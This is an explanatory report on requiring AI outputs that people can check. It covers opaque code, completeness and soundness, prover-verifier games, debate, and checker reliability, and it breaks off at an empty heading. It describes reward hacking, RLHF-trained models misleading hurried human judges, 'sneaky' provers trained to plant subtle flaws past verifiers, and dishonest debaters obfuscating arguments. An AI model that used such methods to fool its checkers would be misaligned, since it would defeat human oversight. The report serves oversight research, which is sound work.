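# Requiring AI Outputs That People Can Check, and What It Costs

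## Outputs nobody can judge

The checkability requirement is a proposed rule that an output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as an answer, a plan or a piece of code, is acceptable only if a given checker can determine whether it is correct or good. The checker may be a person, a person helped by tools, or a program. The rule is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want, and it deals with outputs too complicated or strange for anyone available to evaluate.

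People already rely on some outputs they cannot judge directly. Top chess engines often play moves that grandmasters cannot fully explain, but players trust the engines because they are plainly stronger, as Asimov Press noted in *The Legibility Problem* (2026). Their strength is easy to check because a chess game ends within hours and has a clear result. Much of the work that developers now want from AI has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement errs systematically. Its example is alignment research. If AI systems take over that research, they may return solutions that rest on arguments humans cannot evaluate.

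### Defining alignment by what a system produces

Some definitions of alignment concern motive. Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), counts a system as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. By this definition, a system that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned if it mistakenly thought the operator wanted apples.

Other definitions concern what the system does. Evan Hubinger, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that "we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic". An agent that means well but wrecks the power grid is not impact aligned. Definitions of this type are output-based, meaning they count a system as aligned if a suitable evaluator would approve of what it produces, whatever its motives.

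Focusing on outputs is attractive because they are visible. Nobody has to settle whether a program has motives, or find them among the billions of numbers inside it. Christiano concedes that a broader definition than his would be defensible, but he likes it less because it includes many problems, such as incompetence, that he considers much less urgent.

But an output-based definition depends entirely on the evaluator. One reader of Hubinger's post, who found most of his other definitions confusing, thought impact alignment was more or less clear, and it is clear as long as the evaluators can judge. Hubinger defines an agent as "intent aligned" if the best possible pursuit of its apparent goal would be impact aligned, and he uses intent alignment to define further terms. Those definitions are therefore also incomplete wherever "we" cannot reach a judgement.

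### A sorting routine that its reviewer cannot vouch for

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, an OpenAI paper, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with code that puts a list in order. They imagine a poorly aligned, superhuman AI that sacrifices readability to write very efficient code. Their sample adapts the bitonic sorter, a 1960s method suited to hardware that can make many comparisons at once.

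In its ordinary form, a bitonic merge is fairly easy to follow. It starts with a sequence that rises and then falls. It compares each item in the first half with the item at the same place in the second half, and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. No item in one half is then larger than any item in the other. The merge repeats this step on each half, and on shorter and shorter pieces, until the whole list is in order.

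Suppose a company asks an AI system for a fast sorting routine and receives a few dozen dense lines of arithmetic on list positions, with no named steps or comments. The reviewer, a competent programmer, cannot see why these lines should sort anything. She runs the routine on a thousand lists and all of them come out right, but this doesn't tell her whether it sorts every list. The routine is a compressed bitonic sorter, and the usual bitonic sorter works only when the number of items is a power of two. She cannot follow the arithmetic well enough to tell whether this version lifts that restriction or would return a list of 1,000 items in the wrong order without any warning.

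More testing is of limited help. Twenty different items can arrive in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Sorting networks, which are sorting methods whose sequence of comparisons is fixed in advance, need fewer tests, because a network that correctly sorts every list of n zeros and ones will correctly sort every list of n items of any kind. That reduces the number of tests to 2^n, which is 65,536 for 16 items but about 1.8 × 10^19 for 64. The reviewer can rely on this shortcut only if she knows that the routine is a sorting network, and she was unable to learn that kind of thing from the code.

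So the routine is an opaque output, meaning the chosen checker cannot reach a justified verdict on it. Whether it counts as aligned under an output-based definition depends on the definition's wording. If alignment requires that the evaluator would approve of the output, the routine fails. If alignment requires only that she would not judge the output bad, which is closer to Hubinger's wording, the routine passes. Nobody chose between these wordings with this case in mind, and nothing about the code supports one answer over the other.

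A milder case has occurred in practice. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced AlphaDev, a system that searches for faster sorting code at the level of single processor instructions. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) write in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that one of its discoveries "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". The older code found the smallest of three values A, B and C, while the new code looked only at A and B, which is enough when an earlier step has already put B and C in order.

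Outsiders had trouble judging DeepMind's AI-found sorting code even after it was published. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023), a programmer who maintains a library of basic software functions, ran the published code on three items and got back 2, 1, 3. She took this for an error. Then she read the version that DeepMind had contributed to a public code library, where a comment stated that two of the three items must already be in order. The published code was one component of a sorting routine and could not sort by itself. DeepMind reported speed gains of up to 70% on short sequences and about 1.7% on very long ones, but on Justine's computer, her sorting function ran about 7% faster without the AI-found components.

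Justine settled her doubt quickly. For three items, a program can test the code by trying every ordering, as DeepMind did during the search. DeepMind's engineers also translated the result into C++, which programmers routinely read. Opacity therefore depends on the checker as well as the output, since a checker with better tools or more time may be able to judge what another cannot. The hypothetical routine is opaque to its reviewer when she has to decide whether to install it.

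She has several ways to respond. She could leave the case undecided, holding that the definition covers only outputs that somebody can judge. She could imagine a better evaluator, perhaps herself with a year to spare and a team of specialists, and ask what that evaluator would conclude. She could install the routine, wait for results, and call it good if nothing breaks. Or she could refuse it because she cannot check it, and ask for one that she can. This last response is the checkability requirement, the subject of this report. Researchers have stated exact conditions for it, borrowed in part from the theory of mathematical proof.

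A company that refuses a routine because nobody can judge it may be refusing a flawless one. If so, it has given up some speed and gained only the knowledge of what it is running.

### How training produces outputs of this kind

Today the problem arises mostly with language models, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights by training the program to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue any text plausibly, and developers train it further to make it good at particular tasks.

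One way of doing so is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts with high rewards more likely. AlphaDev is a simple example, though it is not a language model. It built its code one instruction at a time, the training system ran the code on test lists and compared the output with the properly sorted lists, and the reward rose with correctness and speed. The reward did not depend on readability, and in this kind of training, features that don't affect the reward can drift.

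The most convenient source of a reward is a set of problems with known correct answers, called ground truth. Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems, where a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. They expect their approach to matter less in fields where correct answers are too hard or too expensive to collect. People would also have trouble evaluating the output in those fields.

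When there is no answer key, developers often rely on human approval. People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. This turns an output-based definition of alignment into a training method. If the predicted ratings don't perfectly track quality, enough training will produce bad outputs that score well, which researchers call reward hacking. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the same thing happens when human reviewers do the judging, because the mistakes that remain after training tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. An evaluator can therefore confidently approve something wrong, which is worse than being puzzled, because a puzzled reviewer knows she can't judge the output.

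Language models also commonly write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which makes their answers more accurate. These steps look like an explanation, and in mathematics they often serve as one. But a reward that depends only on the final answer gives a model no incentive to write steps that people can follow. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model on correctness alone, its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the final answers remained right.

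### Legibility and explainability

Legibility is the extent to which a checker can follow an output and notice its errors. Kirchner and colleagues consider an output fully legible if a reader understands it well enough to spot any error. They compare such outputs to the written opinions that courts must produce to support their decisions.

Explainability, by contrast, concerns how the system reached its output. An explanation in this sense describes the model's actual reasoning, good or bad. A judge, for example, may decide a case on a hunch and then write an opinion in which every step is sound. Lawyers can check the opinion for errors, but it is a poor record of how the judge reached the decision.

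A system can have either property without the other. If the AI system returns the bitonic sorter in plain form, with each pass named and a short argument for why the passes work, the reviewer can look for errors and expect to find any that exist. But she still can't tell whether the system reproduced a textbook passage from its training data or found the method by trial and error, and she would judge the code the same way in either case.

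An account of how an output was produced can be true and easy to understand without helping anyone judge the output. Engineers have a complete record of how the compressed routine came about. The system generated millions of variants, threw out those that failed a fixed set of tests, and kept the fastest one left. That record gives the reviewer no help with lists outside the test set. True accounts can also be too intricate for anyone to use, since, as Kirchner and colleagues observe, an explanation of a model's reasoning can be arbitrarily complex. They think correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings.

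An explanation can be convincing without being faithful or legible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on how models account for their answers, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's underlying reasoning, from its plausibility. According to the thesis, fluent and persuasive explanations can miss the computations that led to the answer, and the methods for measuring faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Similarly, if a reviewer accepts a smooth argument for a sorting routine but misses a false step, the argument was persuasive but not legible to her.

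The two properties may still tend to go together. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training models to make real use of their stated reasoning also tended to make that reasoning easier to follow. The evidence is a readability score that another language model gave each text. The scoring model did not have to find errors, so the result is better evidence that the reasoning looks clear than that a checker would catch a mistake in it.

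Legibility concerns only an output and its checker, so it seems to suit an output-based definition, though whether it is purely a matter of behavior is open to dispute. A competent system's outputs are not necessarily legible. Kirchner and colleagues point out that, for example, people recognize faces easily but can hardly explain why a particular face belongs to a particular person. A system that names faces may be right nearly every time, yet its past record may be the only evidence a checker has.

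## The rule that only checkable outputs are acceptable

A checker can approve an AI output, disapprove it, or reach no verdict, as the reviewer did with the compressed sorting routine. Under the checkability requirement, an output is acceptable only if she approves it on good grounds. Reaching no verdict therefore counts as a rejection, and whoever supplies the output is responsible for making it possible to judge.

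An output rejected under this rule may still be correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a procedure in which a person questions a language model about a claim and checks the details it supplies. After each check, the person accepts the claim, rejects it, or asks another question. If the allotted questions run out first, the claim is rejected, which the paper explains as "not accepted, not shown to be false". The paper suggests that an interface could report whether a claim was rejected after a check or because the questions ran out. The difference matters because a routine with a known bug needs fixing, while a routine that the checker couldn't judge needs a clearer presentation or a better checker.

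### A definition, a reward or a gate

The rule can be made part of the definition of alignment, so that a system whose outputs the evaluator cannot judge does not count as aligned. This settles the case that the two wordings of the output-based definition left open, but it makes a system's alignment depend on who evaluates it. The same code generator may count as aligned when hardware specialists review its code but not when the company's ordinary programmers do. A system that writes flawless but unreadable code also does not count as aligned, which is odd if alignment is supposed to be a property of the system.

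Developers can also build the rule into the training reward by giving an output the checker can't judge the same low score as a wrong one. Training then makes the system more likely to produce outputs the checker can follow, but it also invites reward hacking, since any wrong output the checker approves earns a high reward. Kirchner and colleagues use a smaller language model as the checker during training and retrain it repeatedly to make it harder to fool.

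Finally, the rule can work as a gate, where a company uses no output until a checker has approved it. A gate needs no access to the system's training, and it puts less pressure on the checker as long as the company doesn't keep asking until something passes. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong solutions and a system submits ten different wrong solutions to the same problem. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Zhang and colleagues offer guarantees for a single review of one fixed claim, and they warn that the error is not controlled when people revise and resubmit.

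### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability as a relation between a prover, the model that writes solutions, and a verifier, which judges them. Let x be a problem and z a proposed solution. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if z gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1. Write π(x) for the solution that prover π gives to problem x, and H for the family of models that π belongs to. The two conditions are:

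- Completeness: for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in H and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness requires that the prover always solves the problem correctly and that the verifier always accepts the solution. Soundness requires that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover in the family produces.

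The verifier's score has no separate value for "no verdict". Under the checkability requirement, the verifier gives a 0 to any output it can't judge. This never breaks soundness, since a 0 can't be a false acceptance, but it breaks completeness whenever the output was correct. A verifier that scored everything 0 would be perfectly sound but useless. Scoring everything 1 would satisfy completeness if the prover never made mistakes, but it would also accept any mistakes the prover did make.

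Both conditions contain v, so they depend on the verifier, as opacity does. The same prover and solutions may fail completeness with one verifier and satisfy it with another.

Soundness also depends on H, so it demands far more than a good record on past outputs. It covers every wrong solution that a model of the same family could write, including those from a sneaky prover, a model rewarded for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Kirchner and colleagues restrict the condition to one family because they want to know whether one intelligent system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training. A verifier that is sound for one family may therefore fail against a larger successor, so a company that upgrades its model has to establish soundness again.

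Neither people nor neural networks meet these conditions exactly. Kirchner and colleagues use approximate versions in which the prover is usually right, the verifier usually accepts its correct solutions, and the verifier seldom accepts wrong solutions that attackers found with limited training. They acknowledge that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the family, so measured soundness covers only the attacks that have been tried.

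### What the rule gains and loses on 100 outputs

Suppose a company receives 100 outputs, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. Its checker can judge 60 of them, 48 correct and 12 wrong. She accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. She can't judge the other 40, of which 22 are correct and 18 wrong, so the company rejects them. On average, the outcome is:

| | Correct | Wrong |
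|---|---|---|
| Judged and accepted | 45.6 | 1.2 |
| Judged and rejected | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Rejected without a verdict | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 70 | 30 |

Without a checker, the company would use all 100 outputs, and 30% of them would be wrong. With the rule, it uses 46.8, and about 2.6% of those are wrong. The rule keeps out 28.8 wrong outputs, but also 24.4 correct ones. Only 2.4 of those correct outputs are lost through the checker's mistakes. The other 22 are lost because the rule treats "no verdict" as rejection, which also keeps out 18 wrong outputs.

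Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong output does. Of the 40 unjudged outputs, 22 were correct and 18 were wrong, so using them all is worthwhile only if a wrong output does less than 22/18, or about 1.2, times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the outputs are advertising slogans, a bad one wastes a few seconds of somebody's attention, and the company should look at all 40. But a sorting routine that silently misorders payments may cost hundreds of times what a faster one saves. Using the outputs that the checker accepted is worthwhile until a wrong one does 38 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

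More generally, if a share p of the unjudged outputs is correct, using them is worthwhile when c/g is below p/(1 − p). At p = 0.9 the threshold is 9, and at p = 0.4 it is about 0.67. But the company doesn't know p, because its checker can't judge these outputs. It could estimate p from later results or from similar problems with known answers, but either estimate may be wrong. The share could also fall if training rewards unjudged outputs, since the errors that survive training tend to be the ones reviewers miss. This seems the best argument for applying the rule even where the stakes are moderate.

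The calculation also treats a rejected output as worth nothing, but a company that can get a readable version of the same solution recovers part of the loss.

### Checkers who hurry, tire or believe too easily

The example assumes that the checker keeps accepting only 10% of the wrong outputs she judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raises the rate at which people accept wrong outputs. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and paid people to judge the models' outputs before and after RLHF. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

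Training barely improved the models at either task, but judges approved their outputs more often. For problems that a model got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. On story questions, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one kind of reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. If the checker in the example accepted 47.9% of wrong outputs, she would let through about 5.7 instead of 1.2, and errors would rise from 2.6% to about 11% of the outputs she accepted.

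The payment scheme also gave judges a reason not to admit doubt. Judges reported how confident they were that an output was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted 50% or less as disapproval, as the checkability requirement does with "no verdict". For programs, a judge earned $2 for reporting 50%, $4 for a correct judgment at 75% confidence, and $2 for an incorrect one at 75%, so a mild guess never paid less than admitting uncertainty. Wen and colleagues designed the payments this way to discourage judges from choosing 50%. A company that pays its reviewers by the number of cases they settle would create the same incentive unintentionally.

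The size of the effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that it cut off the stories so early that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that supplied the reward did not receive the stories, so it could reward little except how convincing an answer sounded. When they reran one of the two story experiments with the full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the models showed no reward hacking.

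Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that cutting off long texts is common in training software. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate human reviewers, who can't read long documents in the time they have. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they find the underlying risk plausible. The 2024 figures are poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence that hurried judges accept many wrong answers when the argument is persuasive, regardless of how the model came to write it.

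Later evidence on persuasion does not depend on this training setup. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust, the share of wrong answers among those users judge correct (2.6% in the example). Users judged more AI answers correct when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave both merits and demerits. A checker who asks only for a justification may therefore do worse than one who also asks for the weak points.

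A good track record can also make a checker less wary. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who had received helpful advice from a language model were more easily persuaded by it later, while a helpful record did not have this effect for human advisers. They had, in a sense, learned something true about the model, but soundness depends on how the check handles the next wrong output, and a run of good outputs is little evidence of that.

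Fatigue is harder to measure because it also affects the studies. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and reported overwhelming cognitive load. The researchers who analyzed the results reported the same load and conceded that it may have influenced them. In their main human test, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution and capped each person's work at four hours to limit fatigue. In an earlier pilot, they had shown ten people solutions from successive stages of training over a month. They consider the pilot's results potentially flawed because the judges may have learned or tired.

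A language model that checks outputs in place of a person doesn't get tired, but fabricated evidence can still mislead it. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested how well language models identify false claims when given fabricated evidence for them. OpenAI's GPT-5 recognized 95.3% of the hardest claims as misinformation without the evidence, 38.8% after one round of it, and 24.6% after five.

### When a limited checker is good enough

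Zhang and colleagues try to state what a fallible checker needs to give any guarantee. They start from the requirement that a useful check have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever arguments the model generates for it. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly performed check, and let c be the lowest chance that the person performs the check properly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). These bounds multiply over successive checks, and the person accepts the claim once the product has fallen to an error level she chose in advance.

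Suppose a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, for example that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap, and checks one at random in each round. If there are 100 requirements, a schedule that violates one of them passes a properly done check 99% of the time. If she does only 90% of her checks properly, a bad schedule can pass each check with probability up to 0.991, so she needs more than 300 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting it down to 5%. But a correct schedule must also pass all of those checks, and it is only guaranteed to do so if she makes no mistakes. The chance of that over 300 checks is 0.9^300, which is practically zero.

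A better check can catch more errors for the same effort. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a reviewer can multiply both sides of the equation AB = C by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with one full multiplication that takes the same total effort. Under their assumptions about the reviewer's reliability, she accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time with the full multiplication, because she sometimes makes a mistake. With the five tests, she accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time.

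A review must be long enough to catch enough errors but short enough that a correct output can be expected to pass, and for some tasks no length meets both requirements. The figures for human reliability in these examples are assumptions. In the model, c rises with effort and expertise and falls with the mental load of each check, while fatigue limits the number of rounds, but nobody has yet measured whether people behave this way. The theory also requires c to hold when an AI model gives accurate answers in a deliberately confusing form, so an average success rate from an experiment would not be enough.

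*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests a model as the checker. One model defends an answer while a second accepts it, rejects it or challenges its weakest point. Answers accepted without revision count as reliable, and the system can withhold the rest or pass them to a person. The prover was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the verifier was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The verifier accepted answers to 77% of graduate-level science questions without revision, and 84.2% of those answers were right. The later paper by Zhang and colleagues reports that, for the same pair of models, 93.5% of accepted answers were right, covering 108 of 198 questions. Accepted answers were clearly more accurate than the others in both papers, but their exact accuracy is uncertain because the two figures differ.

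On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the same verifier accepted 32.1% of the wrong initial answers and 25.0% of the right ones. Sedoc and colleagues think that such failures occur when the verifier lacks the knowledge to judge. If so, the verifier should have given no verdict, but it often approved the answer instead. Requiring checkable outputs protects people only if the checker can tell which outputs she can't judge, which is a separate skill from judging the rest. A stronger pair, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as prover and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, did better on the same questions, accepting 73.5% of right answers and 36.9% of wrong ones.

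### Help from AI critics and debaters

A person can judge more outputs if another AI system searches them for flaws. Suppose a critic, a model trained to find faults, returns a list of five numbers that the compressed sorting routine puts in the wrong order. The reviewer runs the routine on that list and sees the error. She still doesn't understand the code, but she has a justified verdict, and the output is no longer opaque to her. Zhang and colleagues review earlier research which found that criticism written by models helps people find flaws they would otherwise miss.

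Critics are less useful for approval. If the critic finds nothing, the routine may be correct or the critic may be too weak, and the reviewer can't tell which. Approval then depends on how well the critic finds faults, so part of the soundness problem moves from the reviewer to the critic.

Debate is meant to make the search for errors more thorough. In the version that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. If each round halves the disputed part of an argument, ten rounds can narrow 1,000 steps to one, and the judge has to decide only that step.

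Experimental results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which judges did better with two debating models than with a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kirchner and colleagues describe an earlier study in which debates between people did not make judges more accurate under time pressure. Splitting an argument into small steps doesn't guarantee good judgments either. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments in which each judge saw only one step. Verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

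Debate also has a problem that careful judges can't fix, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can present a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks plausible, without knowing which step is wrong. The honest debater may be sure that some step is wrong, since the conclusion is false, but has no practical way to find it. If one of 100 steps is wrong, picking a step at random finds the error 1% of the time. The judge can't simply accept the complaint that some step must be wrong, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a long, correct argument.

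Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied with a different kind of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The two repeat the procedure on that claim until they reach one a person can judge.

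The estimator can give each of 100 plausible steps a 99% probability of being correct without finding the error. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is only about 37%. A dishonest prover who doesn't know which step is wrong doesn't know which estimate to attack. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with roughly as much computation as its opponent uses.

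The main assumption is stability, which means roughly that small errors in the estimates for the smaller claims make little difference to the verdict on the large one. Some good arguments are stable, such as those that support a conclusion with many separate pieces of evidence. A proof in which all 100 steps must hold is not, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. If a correct claim has only unstable arguments, the theorem does not guarantee that an honest prover can get it accepted.

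## Training with prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains the model that writes an argument, until a weaker model can tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones. Debate instead gives the judge a second model that looks for flaws in the argument. Kirchner and colleagues trained large language models with a prover-verifier game in 2024 and reported that the solutions were also easier for people to check than those of a model trained only for correctness. Much of the later work extends, criticizes or reruns their experiment.

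*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game earlier, using small neural networks. A verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question that it can't solve alone, and a stronger prover sends it one message. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers yes, even if yes is wrong. Both gain from an honest message when the true answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier. The verifier can therefore rely on messages only as far as it can check them.

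### Why the verifier has to commit first

A prover-verifier game can settle into a state where no checking happens. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the question.

If the prover chooses first and the verifier then learns to read its messages, the prover learns to send noise. The prover's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to yes. Suppose half of all questions have the answer yes. If the messages let the verifier give the right answer a probability of 99% every time, the prover's loss is very low on the yes questions and very high on the no questions, and it averages about 2.31. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier can do no better than 50% each time, and the prover's average loss is only 0.69.

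Other orders of play fail in different ways. If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can pick "always say yes" whenever yes is right, so it never learns to check anything. If both players choose strategies at the same time, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores every message, because neither can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone.

These failures disappear when the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover does and before seeing the question. The verifier can commit to accepting only what it can confirm, and the prover then does best by sending confirmable messages whenever it has them. In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier picks the strategy that serves it best, given that the prover will respond as well as it can, and neither gains by changing. Anil and colleagues proved that the players in these versions of the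 game are in such an equilibrium exactly when the verifier's rule is complete and sound.

They then trained small networks on simple tasks. In one, each input was a 10 × 10 image of red and blue squares containing a small plus sign, and the verifier had to name the color of the plus but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of a plus in the color it was arguing for. When there was none, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier learned to look at that location to decide the color.

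A verifier can be accurate during training without checking anything, because it may have learned to recognize a "tell", a quirk that appears in the prover's messages when the claim is false. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. They also adjusted the messages directly to get them accepted. The verifier trained in the game still rejected nearly every false claim, while one trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer accepted all of them.

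### One round of training, step by step

Kirchner and colleagues moved the game from yes-or-no questions to written solutions. Their prover has to solve a mathematics problem and show its steps, and their verifier scores the result. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Pretraining the prover took about 1,000 times as much computation as pretraining the verifier, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers. The procedure is:

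1. Split the problems. The researchers took a standard set of grade-school word problems with known answers, added 100,000 similar ones generated with ChatGPT, and divided them at random into two halves. The verifier trains on one half and the prover on the other.
2. Train the verifier. It receives correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct ones higher. In the first round, the wrong solutions are ordinary mistakes by the untrained prover.
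3. Train the prover by reinforcement learning. For each attempt, the researchers randomly assign it a helpful or a sneaky role. The same network plays both, and only its instructions differ. The sneaky instructions ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer and forbid pointing the flaw out.
4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
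5. Return both models to their starting weights and repeat.

Because of the restart, only the verifier's data changes from one round to the next. A trick that worked in round 1 is among the wrong solutions in round 2, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

The verifier learns by comparing a correct solution with a wrong one. Its score for solution z to problem x is V(x, z), which in practice can be any number. The method treats σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)) as the probability that z₁ is the correct solution, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). If the correct solution scores 1.2 and the wrong one −0.4, that probability is σ(1.6), or about 0.83, and training pushes it towards 1.

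### What each role earns

The reward that worked best uses the score relative to other attempts. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and V′ is a solution's score minus the batch average. The reward is:

- (2c − 1)(2h − 1)V′ if V′ is above 0, where c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and h is 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role;
- −1 otherwise.

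Suppose the verifier gives four solutions the scores 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The average is 1.0, and the rewards are:

| Score | V′ | Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | correct | 1 × 1 × 1.5 = +1.5 | 1 × (−1) × 1.5 = −1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | wrong | (−1) × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | (−1) × (−1) × 0.5 = +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | correct | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | wrong | −1 | −1 |

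A helpful prover gets the highest reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and a sneaky prover gets the highest reward for a convincing wrong one. But the helpful prover can also get a higher reward for a fairly convincing wrong solution (−0.5) than for a correct one that scored below average (−1). Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward, which puts being convincing ahead of being correct, because training converged better with it.

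They also tried the opposite priority, with a reward that gives a solution the verifier's score if it fits the prover's role and a fixed −2 if it doesn't. The sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but took longer to make them convincing, and the number of steps it needed to fool the verifier did not rise steadily from round to round.

Their explanation resembles the "tell" in the 2021 experiments. If helpful solutions are mostly correct, sneaky ones are mostly wrong, and the two differ in style, a verifier can score well by recognizing the style without learning to find mistakes. To test this, the researchers trained a very small model to guess which role had produced each solution. With the reward in the table, its guesses were nearly perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last. With the other reward, the two roles stayed easy to tell apart.

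### The theorem and its assumptions

Kirchner and colleagues also proved a version of the 2021 result for written solutions. In the theorem, the verifier's score v runs from 0 to 1, and its aim is to match each solution's correctness. The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the score and on q, which is 1 if the solution fits the assigned role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward must meet two conditions:

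- Any solution that fits the role earns more than any that doesn't: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score earns more: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

Theorem 1 states that a verifier and a helpful prover satisfy completeness and soundness exactly when they form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium with some sneaky prover.

One direction of the proof is short. If completeness and soundness hold, no player can gain by changing strategy. The helpful prover earns the maximum because all its solutions are correct and score 1, the sneaky prover cannot score above 0 with any wrong solution, and the verifier makes no errors.

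Conversely, suppose the players are in equilibrium. The verifier could bring its loss to zero by scoring every solution by its true correctness, so its loss must already be zero. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn a higher reward by switching to a correct solution. It therefore solves every problem, and the verifier scores those solutions 1. If the verifier would give some wrong solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover could earn a higher reward by submitting it, which contradicts the equilibrium. So no such solution exists, and the verifier is sound.

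The proof sets no limit on either player's ability. The verifier can judge correctness perfectly, and the prover can produce any solution, including a correct one to every problem. The theorem therefore shows that the rewards favor the right outcome if the players are capable enough, but not that a small verifier can be sound against a large prover, which is the case that matters for oversight.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real networks depart from the assumptions in other ways. A language model's answers are partly random, and it can represent only some of the possible mappings from problems to solutions. Training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently, so they aim for an approximate, local one. The reward they used in practice breaks the first condition (see the second and third rows of the table). The verifier also leads only in a weak sense, because it learns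 from earlier provers' solutions and doesn't anticipate the next prover.

### Legibility to human judges

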